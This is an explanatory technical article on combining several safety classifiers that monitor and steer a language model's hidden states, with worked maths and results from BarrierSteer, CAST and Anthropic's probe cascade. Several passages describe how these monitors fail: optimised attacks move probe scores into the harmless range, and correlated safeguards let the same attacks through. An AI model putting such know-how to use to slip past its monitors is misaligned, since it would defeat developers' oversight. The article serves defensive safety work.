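# Combining Independently Trained Safety Classifiers in One Language Model

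## What is being combined, and what does the combined system do?

A safety classifier is a small trained function that scores a language model's internal activity as safe or unsafe. Developers concerned about several kinds of harm, such as fraud, malware, or leaks of private data, may attach several classifiers to one model. They then need a rule that turns the scores into one action. The action can be to block the response, or to alter the model's internal activity while it writes so that the response is safer. Combining classifiers is harder when the action is an alteration, because two classifiers may require different alterations at the same time.

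### Hidden states, classifiers and steering

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At every token position, each layer computes a vector of numbers, called the hidden state, and passes it to the next layer. The last layer's output determines the probabilities for the next token. In Qwen2-1.5B, a small open-weight model, the hidden state has 1,536 entries. The model computes it from the current token and all the text before it, including the user's request.

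This makes hidden states useful for detecting harmful use. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe the usual tool, an activation probe, which is a small classifier that takes the monitored model's hidden states as input. The model computes these states anyway, so the only extra computation is running the probe. If the probe's score passes a threshold, the developer's system can apply a mitigation instead of continuing as normal. Google DeepMind now uses such probes in its Gemini models to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, call probes a standard tool for real-time monitoring, but note that every new model and every new area of harm needs its own probe, with its own labels.

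A probe detects; it does not by itself change what the model writes. Steering does. It changes a hidden state during generation and leaves the model's weights alone. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?*, give the conventional form:

h′ = h + λd

Here h is the original hidden state, d is a fixed direction and λ sets the strength. Researchers commonly compute d by averaging the hidden states of two contrasting sets of examples, such as safe and unsafe responses, and subtracting one average from the other. This method is simple, but it applies the same change to every input. According to *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026), several studies have found that a fixed strength can be too weak for some inputs and too strong for others.

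*BarrierSteer* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name in which the safety classifier also supplies the direction for steering the hidden state. The classifier is a smooth function of the hidden state, so it has a gradient, which points in the direction that raises the safety score fastest. This direction changes from one hidden state to another.

### Which sign means safe

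BarrierSteer takes its mathematics from control theory, where high values indicate safety, whereas monitoring work usually scores risk. A barrier b(h) is zero or above when the state h is safe and below zero when it is unsafe, so the safe set is all states with b(h) ≥ 0. With several barriers, the safe set is the intersection of the individual safe sets, so a state is outside it if any barrier is negative.

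Converting between the conventions takes one line. If r is a risk score and τ its threshold, then b = τ − r is a barrier. The highest risk corresponds to the lowest barrier:

min(b₁, …, b_K) = −max(−b₁, …, −b_K)

The same holds for smooth versions of these functions. A soft maximum over risk scores is the same rule as a soft minimum over barriers, with the sign flipped. This helps when reading control papers such as *A Closed-Form Control for Safety Under Input Constraints* (2024), which use soft minimums throughout.

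### How one barrier learns from labelled responses

Tran and colleagues have the model answer prompts that ask for something harmful. A judge model (the classifier that accompanies HarmBench, a benchmark of attacks on language models) labels each whole response safe or unsafe. They then extract the layer-20 hidden state for every token of the response and give each one the response's label. In one experiment, 320 training prompts for a category of harm yielded 131,072 labelled hidden states.

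Giving every token the label of its whole response is crude, because an unsafe response may open with a harmless sentence whose tokens still count as unsafe. Tran and colleagues defend the choice by arguing that a hidden state summarises the prompt and the text so far. This seems reasonable, since a model that has begun to comply with a request for malware is plausibly in a different state from one that has begun to refuse, and a classifier that detects the difference can act before any harmful text appears. Still, no label marks where the harm starts. The study also describes its safe examples as the model's acceptable answers to harmful prompts, not ordinary conversation, so the barrier gets little training on harmless requests that merely sound dangerous.

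The barrier itself is a five-layer neural network. It takes the hidden state through layers of 2,048, 1,024, 512 and 256 units and ends in a single number. For Qwen2-1.5B that comes to 5,910,017 parameters per barrier, which is large by the standards of probes: the simplest one that Wu and Wei fitted to a 7-billion-parameter model has 3,584 weights. Training minimises a hinge loss, a penalty that falls to zero once an example is on the correct side of a line:

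- for a safe state, max(0, −b(h));
- for an unsafe state, max(0, b(h) + ε), multiplied by a weight that sets how much unsafe examples count.

A safe state incurs no penalty if its barrier value is at least zero, nor does an unsafe state if its value is at or below −ε, where ε is a small safety margin.

### Barriers trained together and barriers trained apart

The loss extends to several barriers. A safe state must satisfy all of them, but an unsafe state need only violate one, so the penalty for an unsafe state becomes max(0, min b + ε), where the minimum is over all the barriers. Only the barrier with the lowest value receives a training signal from a given unsafe state, so different barriers can learn to cover different parts of the unsafe region without anyone assigning those parts in advance.

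BarrierSteer's main tests on HarmBench use this joint training, with four barriers ("heads") fitted to one dataset. Tran and colleagues chose four so that the system, with 23.6 million trainable parameters, would be about as large as its nearest rival, SaP, which has 25.7 million. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) introduced SaP, short for Safety Polytope, which encloses the safe region with flat boundaries called facets and uses numerical optimisation to move violating states back inside. The facets are also trained together, on data labelled only as safe or unsafe, with no named categories. Chen and colleagues still found some specialisation, with one facet reacting most strongly to sexual content and another to bullying.

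Tran and colleagues combined independently trained classifiers in only one experiment. They used WildGuardMix, a dataset whose harmful prompts fall into 14 risk categories, trained a separate barrier on each category's data, and then combined the 14 barriers. This experiment covers a single model, Qwen2-1.5B. The HarmBench results span four model families, but they come from heads trained together with one loss function, so they are weaker evidence about classifiers that different teams might build at different times.

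Separate training is attractive mostly for practical reasons. When a new kind of harm turns up, a developer can train and add one more barrier without changing the model or the existing barriers. This is quick. On the HarmBench data for Qwen2-1.5B, extracting hidden states took 15 to 25 minutes and training the barriers took another 2 to 4. A developer can also choose categories for each deployment, so a homework tutor for children and a coding assistant for security researchers can use different barriers.

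Labels may be the tighter constraint, though perhaps less so for large models. Wu and Wei found that a probe for telling true statements from false ones needed 8,200 labels on a 0.5-billion-parameter model to get halfway from chance-level error to its lowest error, but only 240 on a 72-billion-parameter model. Their task and probe differ from BarrierSteer's, so these figures are at most weak evidence about how many labels BarrierSteer needs.

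Separately trained barriers produce scores with no common scale. The hinge loss depends on which side of the line a score falls and whether it clears a small margin, but hardly at all on the score's size. If a barrier classifies every training example with zero loss, multiplying its scores by ten leaves the loss at zero. A score of −2 from a fraud barrier and −0.5 from a privacy barrier therefore does not show that fraud is the more serious problem. Joint training does not fix the scale either, but it compares the heads with one another on every unsafe example, whereas separately trained barriers are first used together at deployment. Their training data can also differ greatly. Unsafe states make up 12.5% of the training data for the copyright barrier and 51% for the cyberattack barrier (own calculation from the published counts).

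One remedy is to calibrate the scores, as Wang and colleagues do in CAM-Steer, which also handles several categories of harm. They use held-out examples to convert each category's raw score into a number between 0 and 1, where 0 means the raw score is in the range typical of safe examples for that category and 1 means it is typical of unsafe examples. BarrierSteer has no comparable step.

### The barrier condition and the correction it implies

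A barrier says which states are safe. It takes a further condition to say how a state should move. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, developed the approach with cars in mind: a controller pursues its goal, and a constraint on its actions keeps the vehicle inside a safe set. BarrierSteer applies the idea to the hidden state. Between one token and the next, the layer-20 state moves from hₜ₋₁ to hₜ, and the difference u₀ = hₜ − hₜ₋₁ is the unsteered movement. The control barrier condition restricts which movements u are acceptable:

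∇b(h) · u + α b(h) ≥ 0

The first term is the rate at which the barrier value b changes if the state moves by u. The second is the current value of b times the steering strength α, which is positive. While b is positive, the condition allows it to fall, but only slowly as it nears zero. At zero, b cannot fall. Once b is negative, it must rise, and the larger the violation, the faster it must rise.

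If u₀ meets the condition, nothing needs to change. If it does not, the sensible repair is the smallest change to u₀ that does meet it. Any movement at right angles to the gradient leaves the barrier value where it was (to a first approximation), so the smallest change runs straight along the gradient:

u = u₀ + [max(0, −(α b + ∇b · u₀)) / |∇b|²] ∇b

The numerator is the amount by which u₀ misses the condition. Dividing it by the squared length of the gradient gives the push needed to meet the condition exactly. The model then continues generating text from the steered state, hₜ₋₁ + u.

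In an invented example, b = −0.5, α = 0.1, the gradient has length 2, and the latest movement lowered the barrier at a rate of 0.3, so ∇b · u₀ = −0.3. The shortfall is 0.05 + 0.3 = 0.35, and the correction moves the state a distance of 0.35 / 2 = 0.175 along the gradient. The barrier value rises by about 0.35, from −0.5 to roughly −0.15. The state is closer to the safe set but still outside it. Tran and colleagues state explicitly that one correction need not bring a state all the way back.

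In the example, 0.3 of the 0.35 correction cancels the latest movement away from safety, and the remaining 0.05 comes from the depth of the violation. Raising α enlarges the second part, but it also somewhat increases refusals and reduces accuracy. Because the correction depends on the latest movement, a state outside the safe set may receive none if that movement was already raising the barrier value fast enough.

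The lack of a common scale does not affect the correction here, because multiplying b by ten also multiplies its gradient by ten, and the two factors cancel. It causes problems only when a rule compares the values of different barriers or adds up functions of them.

### When, in which direction, how hard

Any method of this kind must specify when to intervene, in which direction to move the hidden state, and how far to move it. With one barrier, BarrierSteer intervenes when b is below zero and moves the hidden state along the gradient by an amount that depends on how far below zero b is. It can therefore intervene later than the textbook condition, which can require a correction while b is still positive but falling fast.

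Other methods differ in when and how strongly they steer. *GAPS* (2026), which treats the timing of steering as a separate choice, describes CAST, which switches steering on or off according to the hidden state, and DSAS, which scales the strength of steering with a probe's output. CAM-Steer acts once, on the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything.

A test by Tran and colleagues on Gemma-2-9B suggests that correcting a model at the right time is not enough to stop attacks. They kept BarrierSteer's learned barrier as the trigger but replaced its correction with a fixed one. Attacks succeeded 19.5% of the time against the undefended model. Adding a fixed direction whenever the barrier fired reduced this to 18.2%, and removing a fixed direction reduced it to 12.5%. BarrierSteer's own correction reduced it to zero. The test changed the correction's direction and strength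 together, so it does not show which mattered more.

None of these answers carries over to 14 barriers without additions, because several barriers may be negative at once, each with its own gradient and shortfall, and a movement that raises one can lower another.

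## When should several safety classifiers trigger an intervention?

A single barrier triggers an intervention based on one comparison, but a developer using fourteen must decide how many alarms, and from which classifiers, justify changing the hidden state. Developers of any monitoring system with more than one detector face the same choice, and much of the evidence comes from systems that block a response instead of steering it.

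Under the simplest rule, any-alarm, the system intervenes when any classifier's score crosses its threshold. Tran and colleagues use this rule in BarrierSteer, which leaves a hidden state alone only if every barrier is zero or above. A k-of-n rule requires at least k of the n classifiers to raise an alarm, and a majority vote is the case where k is more than half of n. With barriers, any-alarm intervenes when the lowest value is negative, and k-of-n intervenes when the k-th lowest value is negative.

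An averaging rule averages the classifiers' scores, perhaps with weights, and compares the result with one threshold. It uses more information than a vote because a score far past its threshold counts for more than a marginal one. But it needs scores on a common scale, which separately trained classifiers lack, and the other scores can outweigh a single alarm. If one classifier raises an alarm with a score of −2 and thirteen others score +0.5, the average is about +0.32 and the rule doesn't trigger an intervention.

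### Fourteen detectors, one response

Suppose each of fourteen detectors raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless responses and catches 90% of the harm it can recognise. The table compares three rules (own calculation). The last two columns assume that the detectors err independently.

| Rule | False alarms, independent errors | False alarms, identical errors | Catches a harm only one detector recognises | Catches a harm all fourteen recognise |
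|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any alarm | 13.1% | 1% | 91% | over 99.99% |
| Two of fourteen | 0.84% | 1% | 11% | over 99.99% |
| Majority (eight) | almost 0% | 1% | almost 0% | 99.98% |

Under any-alarm, a harmless response passes only if none of the fourteen detectors flags it. If each detector has a 1% false-alarm rate and their errors are independent, 0.99¹⁴ or 86.9% of harmless responses pass, and the other 13.1% are false alarms. Most of these involve exactly one detector, so requiring a second alarm removes nearly all of them. If the detectors always err on the same responses, they act as one detector, and every rule has a 1% false-alarm rate. Independence is close to the worst case for any-alarm, because the rate cannot exceed 14%, the sum of the individual rates.

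If only one detector can recognise the harm, however, requiring two of the fourteen to fire catches about 11% of cases. Almost all of these are caught because one of the other thirteen raises a false alarm at the same time as the right detector fires. Voting therefore suits detectors that look for the same harm, while intervening on any alarm works better for specialists. BarrierSteer's fourteen barriers probably fall between these two cases. Copyright and violence have little in common, but the dataset also separates private information from sensitive information, and a barrier for one may well respond to the other.

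A developer can keep the any-alarm rule and make each detector stricter. To hold the combined false-alarm rate at 1% with independent errors, each detector can fire on only 0.07% of harmless responses, about one in 1,400 (own calculation). A stricter threshold misses more harm, and how much more depends on the detector. Measuring such a low rate with any confidence also takes many thousands of harmless examples.

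### Checking at every token

The table counts one verdict per detector per response, but BarrierSteer evaluates every barrier at every token. A 200-token response with fourteen barriers therefore involves 2,800 checks. If each check had an independent one-in-10,000 chance of a false alarm, 24% of harmless responses would trigger at least one correction (own calculation). Hidden states at neighbouring tokens resemble each other, so false alarms should cluster and affect fewer responses than this, but the chance of at least one false alarm still rises with response length.

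Kramár and colleagues used a single linear probe to detect cyberattack requests in prompts, and compared two ways of combining its token-by-token scores into one verdict. On very long harmless prompts, with a mean length of more than 900,000 tokens, averaging the scores over the whole prompt gave a false alarm rate of 0.5%, while taking the peak of a running average that favours recent tokens gave 13.55%. On short harmless prompts, both methods had a false alarm rate of about 1%.

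Averaging over all tokens does not solve this problem, though, because it dilutes a short harmful passage. That version missed 99.13% of the attacks placed in long prompts, whereas the running average missed 1.73%. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests averages within windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average. It raised false alarms on 1.23% of the long harmless prompts and missed 3.03% of the attacks in long prompts. It also learns which tokens to weight, so the windows alone may not explain the improvement.

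### How much should each alarm count?

Chair and Varshney (1986) derived the optimal way to combine yes-or-no decisions from several sensors whose errors are independent. Let dᵢ be the share of harmful responses that detector i catches and fᵢ its false-alarm rate. Each detector contributes a log-likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly its output favours "harmful" over "harmless":

- an alarm adds ln(dᵢ / fᵢ);
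- silence adds ln((1 − dᵢ) / (1 − fᵢ)), normally a negative number.

The system intervenes if the total exceeds a threshold, which depends on how common harm is and how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm.

For a detector that catches 90% of harmful responses with 1% false alarms, an alarm adds 4.50 to the total and silence subtracts 2.29. With fourteen such detectors of the same harm, the total turns positive at five alarms. If only one response in 1,000 is harmful and the two kinds of error are equally bad, the optimal rule requires six alarms (own calculation). The best k for detectors of the same harm therefore depends on their error rates and on how rare the harm is, and it need not be one, two or a majority.

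Applying the formula carelessly to specialist detectors gives badly wrong results. One alarm and thirteen silences would total −25.3, overwhelming evidence that the response is harmless, even though a fraud detector's silence is not evidence about malware. Suppose instead that a harmful response is equally likely to belong to any of fourteen kinds, and that only the matching detector can recognise it. Then a single alarm multiplies the odds of harm by 6.5, and a second alarm only doubles them (own calculation). The any-alarm rule works here because the first alarm provides most of the useful evidence.

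Even so, when one response in 1,000 is harmful, the any-alarm rule in the worked example produces about 144 false alarms for every true one. That would be far too many if each alarm ended the conversation, but it may be acceptable if each alarm only makes a small correction to the hidden state, which can leave a harmless answer intact. A system that steers can therefore use a more sensitive trigger than one that blocks, provided its corrections have little effect on harmless text.

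Some detectors output probabilities instead of yes-or-no decisions, and a developer can combine these by multiplying or adding them. *On Combining Classifiers* (Kittler and colleagues, 1998) derived both rules from a common probabilistic framework and found that adding the probabilities tolerated errors in the individual estimates better. With multiplication, a single mistaken estimate near zero can override the other detectors by pulling the whole product towards zero. A system can also learn how much weight to give each detector while it is in use. AEGIS (Ghosh and colleagues, 2024), an early example for language models, did this with several safety models.

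### Logical conditions

The any-alarm rule is a logical OR, and a developer may want other logic as well. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, built this into CAST, which uses two kinds of vector. A condition vector c marks a type of request, such as hate speech, and a behaviour vector pushes the model towards refusal. At a chosen layer, CAST computes the cosine similarity between the hidden state h and its projection onto c. This equals

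|h · c| / (|h| |c|)

and measures how closely h lines up with c, in either direction. In practice Lee and colleagues also pass the projection through a non-linear function. If the similarity passes a threshold, CAST adds the behaviour vector at every later step of generation. A grid search chooses the layer, the threshold and whether "passing" means being above or below it.

With two categories, the system intervenes if the similarity for either adult content or social stereotypes exceeds that category's threshold. Each category has its own threshold and layer, so the scores don't need a common scale.

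Reversing a comparison creates a NOT rule, which triggers when a condition is not met. For example, "if the request is not about health, refuse" turns a general model into a health assistant. Lee and colleagues found that such rules also blocked categories absent from training, such as gambling and malware, because they refuse everything outside the permitted area. The rules worked better when that area was distinctive. Restricting a model to hate speech, an unrealistic but clear test case, was more effective than restricting it to legal opinions, which are more similar to other requests.

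Several rules can run at once with different actions. For example, one might add refusal for legal questions while another removes it elsewhere. Lee and colleagues report that such combinations can weaken the refusals they are meant to add, because the rules conflict. Even when every rule triggers correctly, the result can be poor if their changes to the hidden state counteract each other.

The main test of CAST used one condition for harm in general. CAST raised Qwen 1.5 Chat's refusal rate from 45.8% to 90.7% on 450 harmful prompts and from zero to 2.2% on 500 harmless ones. It raised Hermes 2 Pro's refusal rate from 19.3% to 83.3% on the harmful prompts and from 1.0% to 2.4% on the harmless ones. The harmless prompts came from Alpaca, a set of general instructions, so the test gives little evidence about how CAST handles harmless requests that sound dangerous.

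CAST did less well in a later comparison by Wang and colleagues, who were testing it as a rival to their own method. Across seven harm categories, Llama-3.1-8B resisted 69.14% of harmful prompts with CAST and 72.43% without it. On Qwen3-8B, with prompts that each mixed several harms, CAST raised resistance slightly, from 83.28% to 85.35%. The results do not show whether a bad trigger or a weak refusal vector was responsible for the drop on Llama, but they suggest that the large gains in the original test depend on the model and the prompts.

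### When detectors fail together

Separately trained classifiers may still make correlated errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 language models. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both answered a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for shared developers. Buying detectors from several suppliers may therefore add less diversity than it appears to, especially if all the detectors are accurate.

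When models share errors, a majority vote can be less accurate than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of fifteen models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but majority voting provides no way to identify which one. *Hidden Clones* (2026) reports that seventeen models that process images and text had the statistical power of 2.86 independent voters. Averaging scores has the same weakness. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) explains that averaging suppresses errors that individual judges make alone but leaves errors that all of them share.

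These studies concern answering questions and judging text, where someone still has to find the right answer among fifteen conflicting ones. Safety detectors are easier to combine because the developer can intervene when any one of fifteen fires, as long as they can tolerate the false alarms.

More direct evidence comes from Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*. They start from the probability that an attack gets past two safeguards which both see the same prompt. If the safeguards fail with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their failures have correlation ρ, that probability is

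p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

If each safeguard misses 20% of attacks (p₁ = p₂ = 20%) and their failures are independent, 4% of attacks get past both. If the failures have a correlation of 0.6, 13.6% do (own calculation). The second safeguard still helps, since one alone would admit 20%, but much less than it would if the failures were independent.

Alotaibi and Ahmed then placed seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an older open-weight model. The safeguards included an 8-billion-parameter guard model that classifies text, two linear probes on hidden states and a filter for improbable wording. Using 100 harmful requests, the researchers attacked each safeguard separately with prompts optimised against it and recorded which requests got through.

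Harmful answers are easier to elicit for some requests than for others, so interpreting the overlap requires a baseline. Two independent runs of the attack on the undefended model succeeded on similar requests, with a correlation of 0.62. None of the 21 pairs of safeguards exceeded that correlation by more than noise could explain. The safeguards did not fail independently, but much of the overlap may come from the requests rather than from similarities between the safeguards. These correlations are not the ρ in the formula, because each safeguard faced different prompts. They show whether two safeguards are vulnerable to the same kinds of harmful request, but an attack on a deployed pair succeeds only if both miss the same prompt.

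Most of the stack's protection also came from one safeguard, the guard model. It cut the main attack's success rate from 74% to 3%, while five of the other six safeguards made no measurable difference. Against a second type of attack, the guard model let 19% through. One probe separated ordinary harmful prompts from harmless ones well, but it blocked none of the attacked prompts because the attack moved their scores into the range typical of harmless text. Any trigger that reads hidden states could fail the same way, though these were linear probes on prompts, whereas BarrierSteer trains non-linear barriers on responses that attacks elicited.

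False alarms also accumulated. Alotaibi and Ahmed set four of the safeguards to block 1% of 805 general instructions. The full stack refused 83% of harmless test prompts, compared with the 60% estimated from the safeguards' separate results. The other three safeguards had no such 1% setting and may account for much of the total, and the test prompts were harder than everyday ones. Even so, a threshold that blocks 1% of one set of harmless text may not block 1% of another, so the 13.1% in the worked example may be too low for a real deployment.

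### How production systems combine detectors

Anthropic's latest published design for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons avoids both a simple vote and any-alarm. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a cascade with two stages. A linear probe first reads the hidden states of the protected model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, as it writes. If the probe's score exceeds a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a text classifier built from a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It then combines the raw scores (logits) of both:

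z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

The system refuses if this final score is too high. An alarm from the probe only triggers a second check, so the probe can be far more sensitive than a detector that blocks exchanges by itself. In a month-long trial on production traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges and the complete system flagged 0.05% for refusal, or roughly one in 110 escalated exchanges (own calculation).

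Cunningham and colleagues smooth the probe's output so that one odd token doesn't end a response. During training they average its scores over 16 tokens, and in live use they keep a running average, which requires storing only one number. The training loss also gives little weight to tokens that the probe scores as harmless, so the probe can treat a harmless opening as harmless even when the response later turns harmful. This addresses a problem that remains in BarrierSteer's training, which labels every token with the verdict on the whole response.

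The table sets the cascade beside three earlier designs. An exchange classifier reads the response together with the request.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the previous generation | Production traffic refused | Serious vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers (previous generation) | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
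| Small, then larger text classifier | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then probe plus text classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The new system uses about 40 times less computation than the single exchange classifier and about eight times less than the cascade of two text classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues call it the most robust system they tested, but the evidence that it improves on the previous cascade is weak. One serious vulnerability was found in 198,000 attempts, and at the previous cascade's rate of discovery one would expect 1.7 (own calculation). The new system's refusal rate is slightly higher than that of the two designs before it.

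A separate experiment helps explain why the probe and the text classifier work well together. On about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to break the safeguards, the two detectors' scores were less correlated than those of two text classifiers, and combining them stopped more attacks than either did alone. Equal weights worked nearly as well as the best weights. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights on the same data they used for testing, so the measured gain may be somewhat too high. The lower correlation makes sense because the probe reads the protected model's hidden states, while the text classifier processes the text separately. Fourteen barriers that all read layer 20 of one model lack that source of diversity.

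For cyberattack requests, Kramár and colleagues tested a cascade with two thresholds. The system accepts a prompt if the probe's score is at or below the lower threshold and flags it if the score is at or above the upper one. Between the thresholds, a prompted language model decides alone. Consulting Gemini 2.5 Flash on about 8% of prompts gave a lower weighted error than using either the probe or Flash alone. Kramár and colleagues also report that a cascade can beat Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. The error bars overlap, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

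In both systems the two detectors look for the same kind of harm, so it makes sense to average their scores or defer to a more accurate detector. Neither study tests a large set of specialists. A developer could still use fourteen barriers as a first stage, flag a response if any of them raises an alarm, and have a text classifier review the flagged responses. In the worked example, the 13.1% of harmless responses that raise an alarm would then require extra computation, but most would not be corrected. The developer would have to run a second model, and the review would delay the correction, which BarrierSteer is meant to apply to the hidden state immediately.

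## How does a quadratic program enforce all barriers, or only the worst two?

Once the trigger fires, the system applies one movement to the hidden state, however many barriers are negative. For a single barrier, BarrierSteer uses the smallest change to the model's own movement that meets the barrier's condition. The natural extension to several barriers is the smallest change that meets all their conditions at once. A quadratic program (QP) finds this change by minimising a squared distance subject to linear conditions. Tran and colleagues test a version that includes every barrier and another, Top-2, that includes only the two most violated.

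With K barriers, the full program is:

minimise |u − u₀|²

subject to ∇bₖ(h) · u + α bₖ(h) ≥ 0 for every k from 1 to K

Here u₀ is the unsteered movement of the hidden state and u is the movement that replaces it. Each barrier has a curved boundary, but the program uses only the barrier's value and gradient at the current state, so each condition is linear in u and rules out everything on one side of a flat boundary in the space of possible movements. If any movements remain, the solution is the one closest to u₀, and it is unique.

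As written, the program covers barriers with positive values as well as negative ones. This matters because a correction for one kind of harm can push the state out of the safe set for another.

Let gₖ be the gradient of barrier k, and let sₖ = −(α bₖ + gₖ · u₀) be its shortfall, the amount by which the unsteered movement u₀ falls short of the condition. If w = u − u₀ is the correction, each condition becomes gₖ · w ≥ sₖ, and the program's solution is the shortest w that satisfies them all.

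### One unknown per barrier

In Qwen2-1.5B the correction w has 1,536 entries, and in Llama-2-7B it has 4,096. Tran and colleagues give this size as the reason why solving the program directly is inefficient. But most of those entries are not really free. As with a single barrier, any movement at right angles to all the gradients only makes the correction longer, so the shortest correction is a weighted sum of the gradients:

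w = λ₁g₁ + λ₂g₂ + … + λ_K g_K

with one unknown weight λₖ per barrier. None of these weights can be negative. A negative weight would hold a barrier down to exactly the level its condition requires, and letting it rise further would give a shorter correction.

The standard method of multipliers turns this into a problem in the weights alone. It treats λₖ as a price for missing condition k and forms

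½|w|² − Σₖ λₖ(gₖ · w − sₖ)

Minimising this expression over w gives the weighted sum of gradients above. Substituting that sum back in leaves:

maximise Σₖ λₖsₖ − ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ λᵢλⱼGᵢⱼ, with every λₖ ≥ 0

where Gᵢⱼ = gᵢ · gⱼ is the dot product of two gradients. The size of the hidden state now matters only for calculating these dot products. With fourteen barriers, there are 14 unknowns and 105 different dot products, whether the hidden state has 1,536 entries or 4,096 (own calculation). At the solution, a barrier has a positive weight only if its condition holds exactly, with no room to spare.

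So the size of the hidden state is not the main obstacle to solving the program. The system must still compute a gradient for every barrier, and in Tran and colleagues' timings this step accounts for nearly all of the increase in computing time as barriers are added. Small quadratic programs can be solved very quickly. Ames and colleagues cite controllers of this type that ran 200 to 1,000 times a second on a walking robot and on scale-model cars.

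Differences in scale between separately trained barriers also don't affect the full program, because rescaling a barrier does not change which movements its condition permits. A developer can therefore add another team's barrier without first calibrating its scores.

### The closed form for two barriers

With two barriers, a short calculation replaces the numerical solver. A correction of λ₁g₁ raises barrier 1 by λ₁G₁₁ and changes barrier 2 by λ₁G₁₂. To correct barrier 1 alone, the system sets λ₁ = s₁/G₁₁, which is the single-barrier formula again. This changes barrier 2 by G₁₂s₁/G₁₁. If that is at least s₂, both conditions hold and nothing more is necessary. The same reasoning applies with the barriers swapped. If neither single correction is enough, both conditions must hold exactly:

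λ₁G₁₁ + λ₂G₁₂ = s₁

λ₁G₁₂ + λ₂G₂₂ = s₂

Solving this pair of equations gives the last row of the table, where D = G₁₁G₂₂ − G₁₂².

| Case | Applies when | λ₁ | λ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction needed | s₁ ≤ 0 and s₂ ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Correcting barrier 1 is enough | s₁ > 0 and G₁₂s₁/G₁₁ ≥ s₂ | s₁/G₁₁ | 0 |
| Correcting barrier 2 is enough | s₂ > 0 and G₁₂s₂/G₂₂ ≥ s₁ | 0 | s₂/G₂₂ |
| Both barriers need enforcing | none of the above | (G₂₂s₁ − G₁₂s₂)/D | (G₁₁s₂ − G₁₂s₁)/D |

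The sign of G₁₂ shows how the two barriers interact. If it is positive, the gradients point in broadly similar directions, and correcting one barrier helps the other. If it is zero, the gradients are at right angles, and the two single-barrier corrections add up. If it is negative, each correction partly undoes the other, so when both barriers have a shortfall, both weights must be larger than they would be separately. When G₁₂ is negative, a barrier with no shortfall can also need a positive weight, because correcting the other barrier would otherwise break its condition.

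The formulas in the appendix of Tran and colleagues' paper contain a sign error that affects anyone implementing the method from them. The appendix works with α bₖ + gₖ · u₀, which is the shortfall with its sign reversed, so it is negative when the unsteered movement fails the condition. The formulas then apply max(0, ·) to it. As printed, they give a lone violated barrier a weight of zero, and they push a state that already meets its conditions towards the limit of one of them. Replacing max with min throughout corrects the formulas (own check). Tran and colleagues measured large reductions in successful attacks, which suggests that their code does not contain the error.

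### An example with three barriers

An invented example shows what happens when a rule leaves a barrier out. The hidden state has three entries. The three barriers are linear, so the calculated changes in their values are exact.

| Barrier | Current value | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | (1, 0, 0) |
| 2 | −0.8 | (0, 1, 0) |
| 3 | 0.5 | (−0.8, 0, 0.6) |

Suppose u₀ = 0 and α = 1, so each condition requires its barrier to end at zero or above. Barriers 1 and 2 are violated and barrier 3 is not. The gradients of barriers 1 and 3 point in largely opposite directions, so moving one unit along barrier 1's gradient lowers barrier 3 by 0.8.

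The next table gives the result of three rules (own calculation).

| Barriers enforced | Movement | Length | Values afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the worst | (1, 0, 0) | 1.00 | 0, −0.8, −0.3 |
| The worst two (Top-2) | (1, 0.8, 0) | 1.28 | 0, 0, −0.3 |
| All three (full program) | (1, 0.8, 0.5) | 1.37 | 0, 0, 0 |

Correcting only the worst barrier leaves the second unchanged and violates the third. Correcting the worst two (Top-2) repairs both initial violations but also violates the third. The full program moves the state a further 0.5 along the third axis, which raises barrier 3 without affecting the others. Its total movement is only about 7% longer than Top-2's.

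The weights in the full solution are about 1.67, 0.8 and 0.83. Barrier 1's weight was 1 when the system corrected it alone. It rises to 1.67 here because the push along barrier 3's gradient cancels part of the push along barrier 1's. Barrier 3 was positive at the start, so a program that included only the violated barriers would have left it out and given the same answer as Top-2.

### What Top-2 leaves out

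Top-2 evaluates every barrier, then applies the closed form to the two with the lowest values. Using only two keeps the formula short, because each condition can hold with equality or with slack, which gives four cases for two barriers and 16,384 for fourteen (own calculation). Top-2 also needs only two gradients, however many barriers there are.

With fourteen barriers, though, Top-2 leaves twelve unenforced. Tran and colleagues acknowledge this can be a weakness when there are many categories, and recommend Top-2 mainly as a simple comparison. In their test with fourteen separately trained barriers, 10.6% of responses were harmful under Top-2, compared with 1.8% under the full program.

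Ranking barriers by value also brings back the scale problem, since a violated barrier can rank among the worst two just by having larger scores. Dividing each shortfall by the length of its gradient would rank them more fairly, because the result is the distance the state must move to correct that barrier alone. But the system would then have to compute every gradient, which would lose much of the saving in computation.

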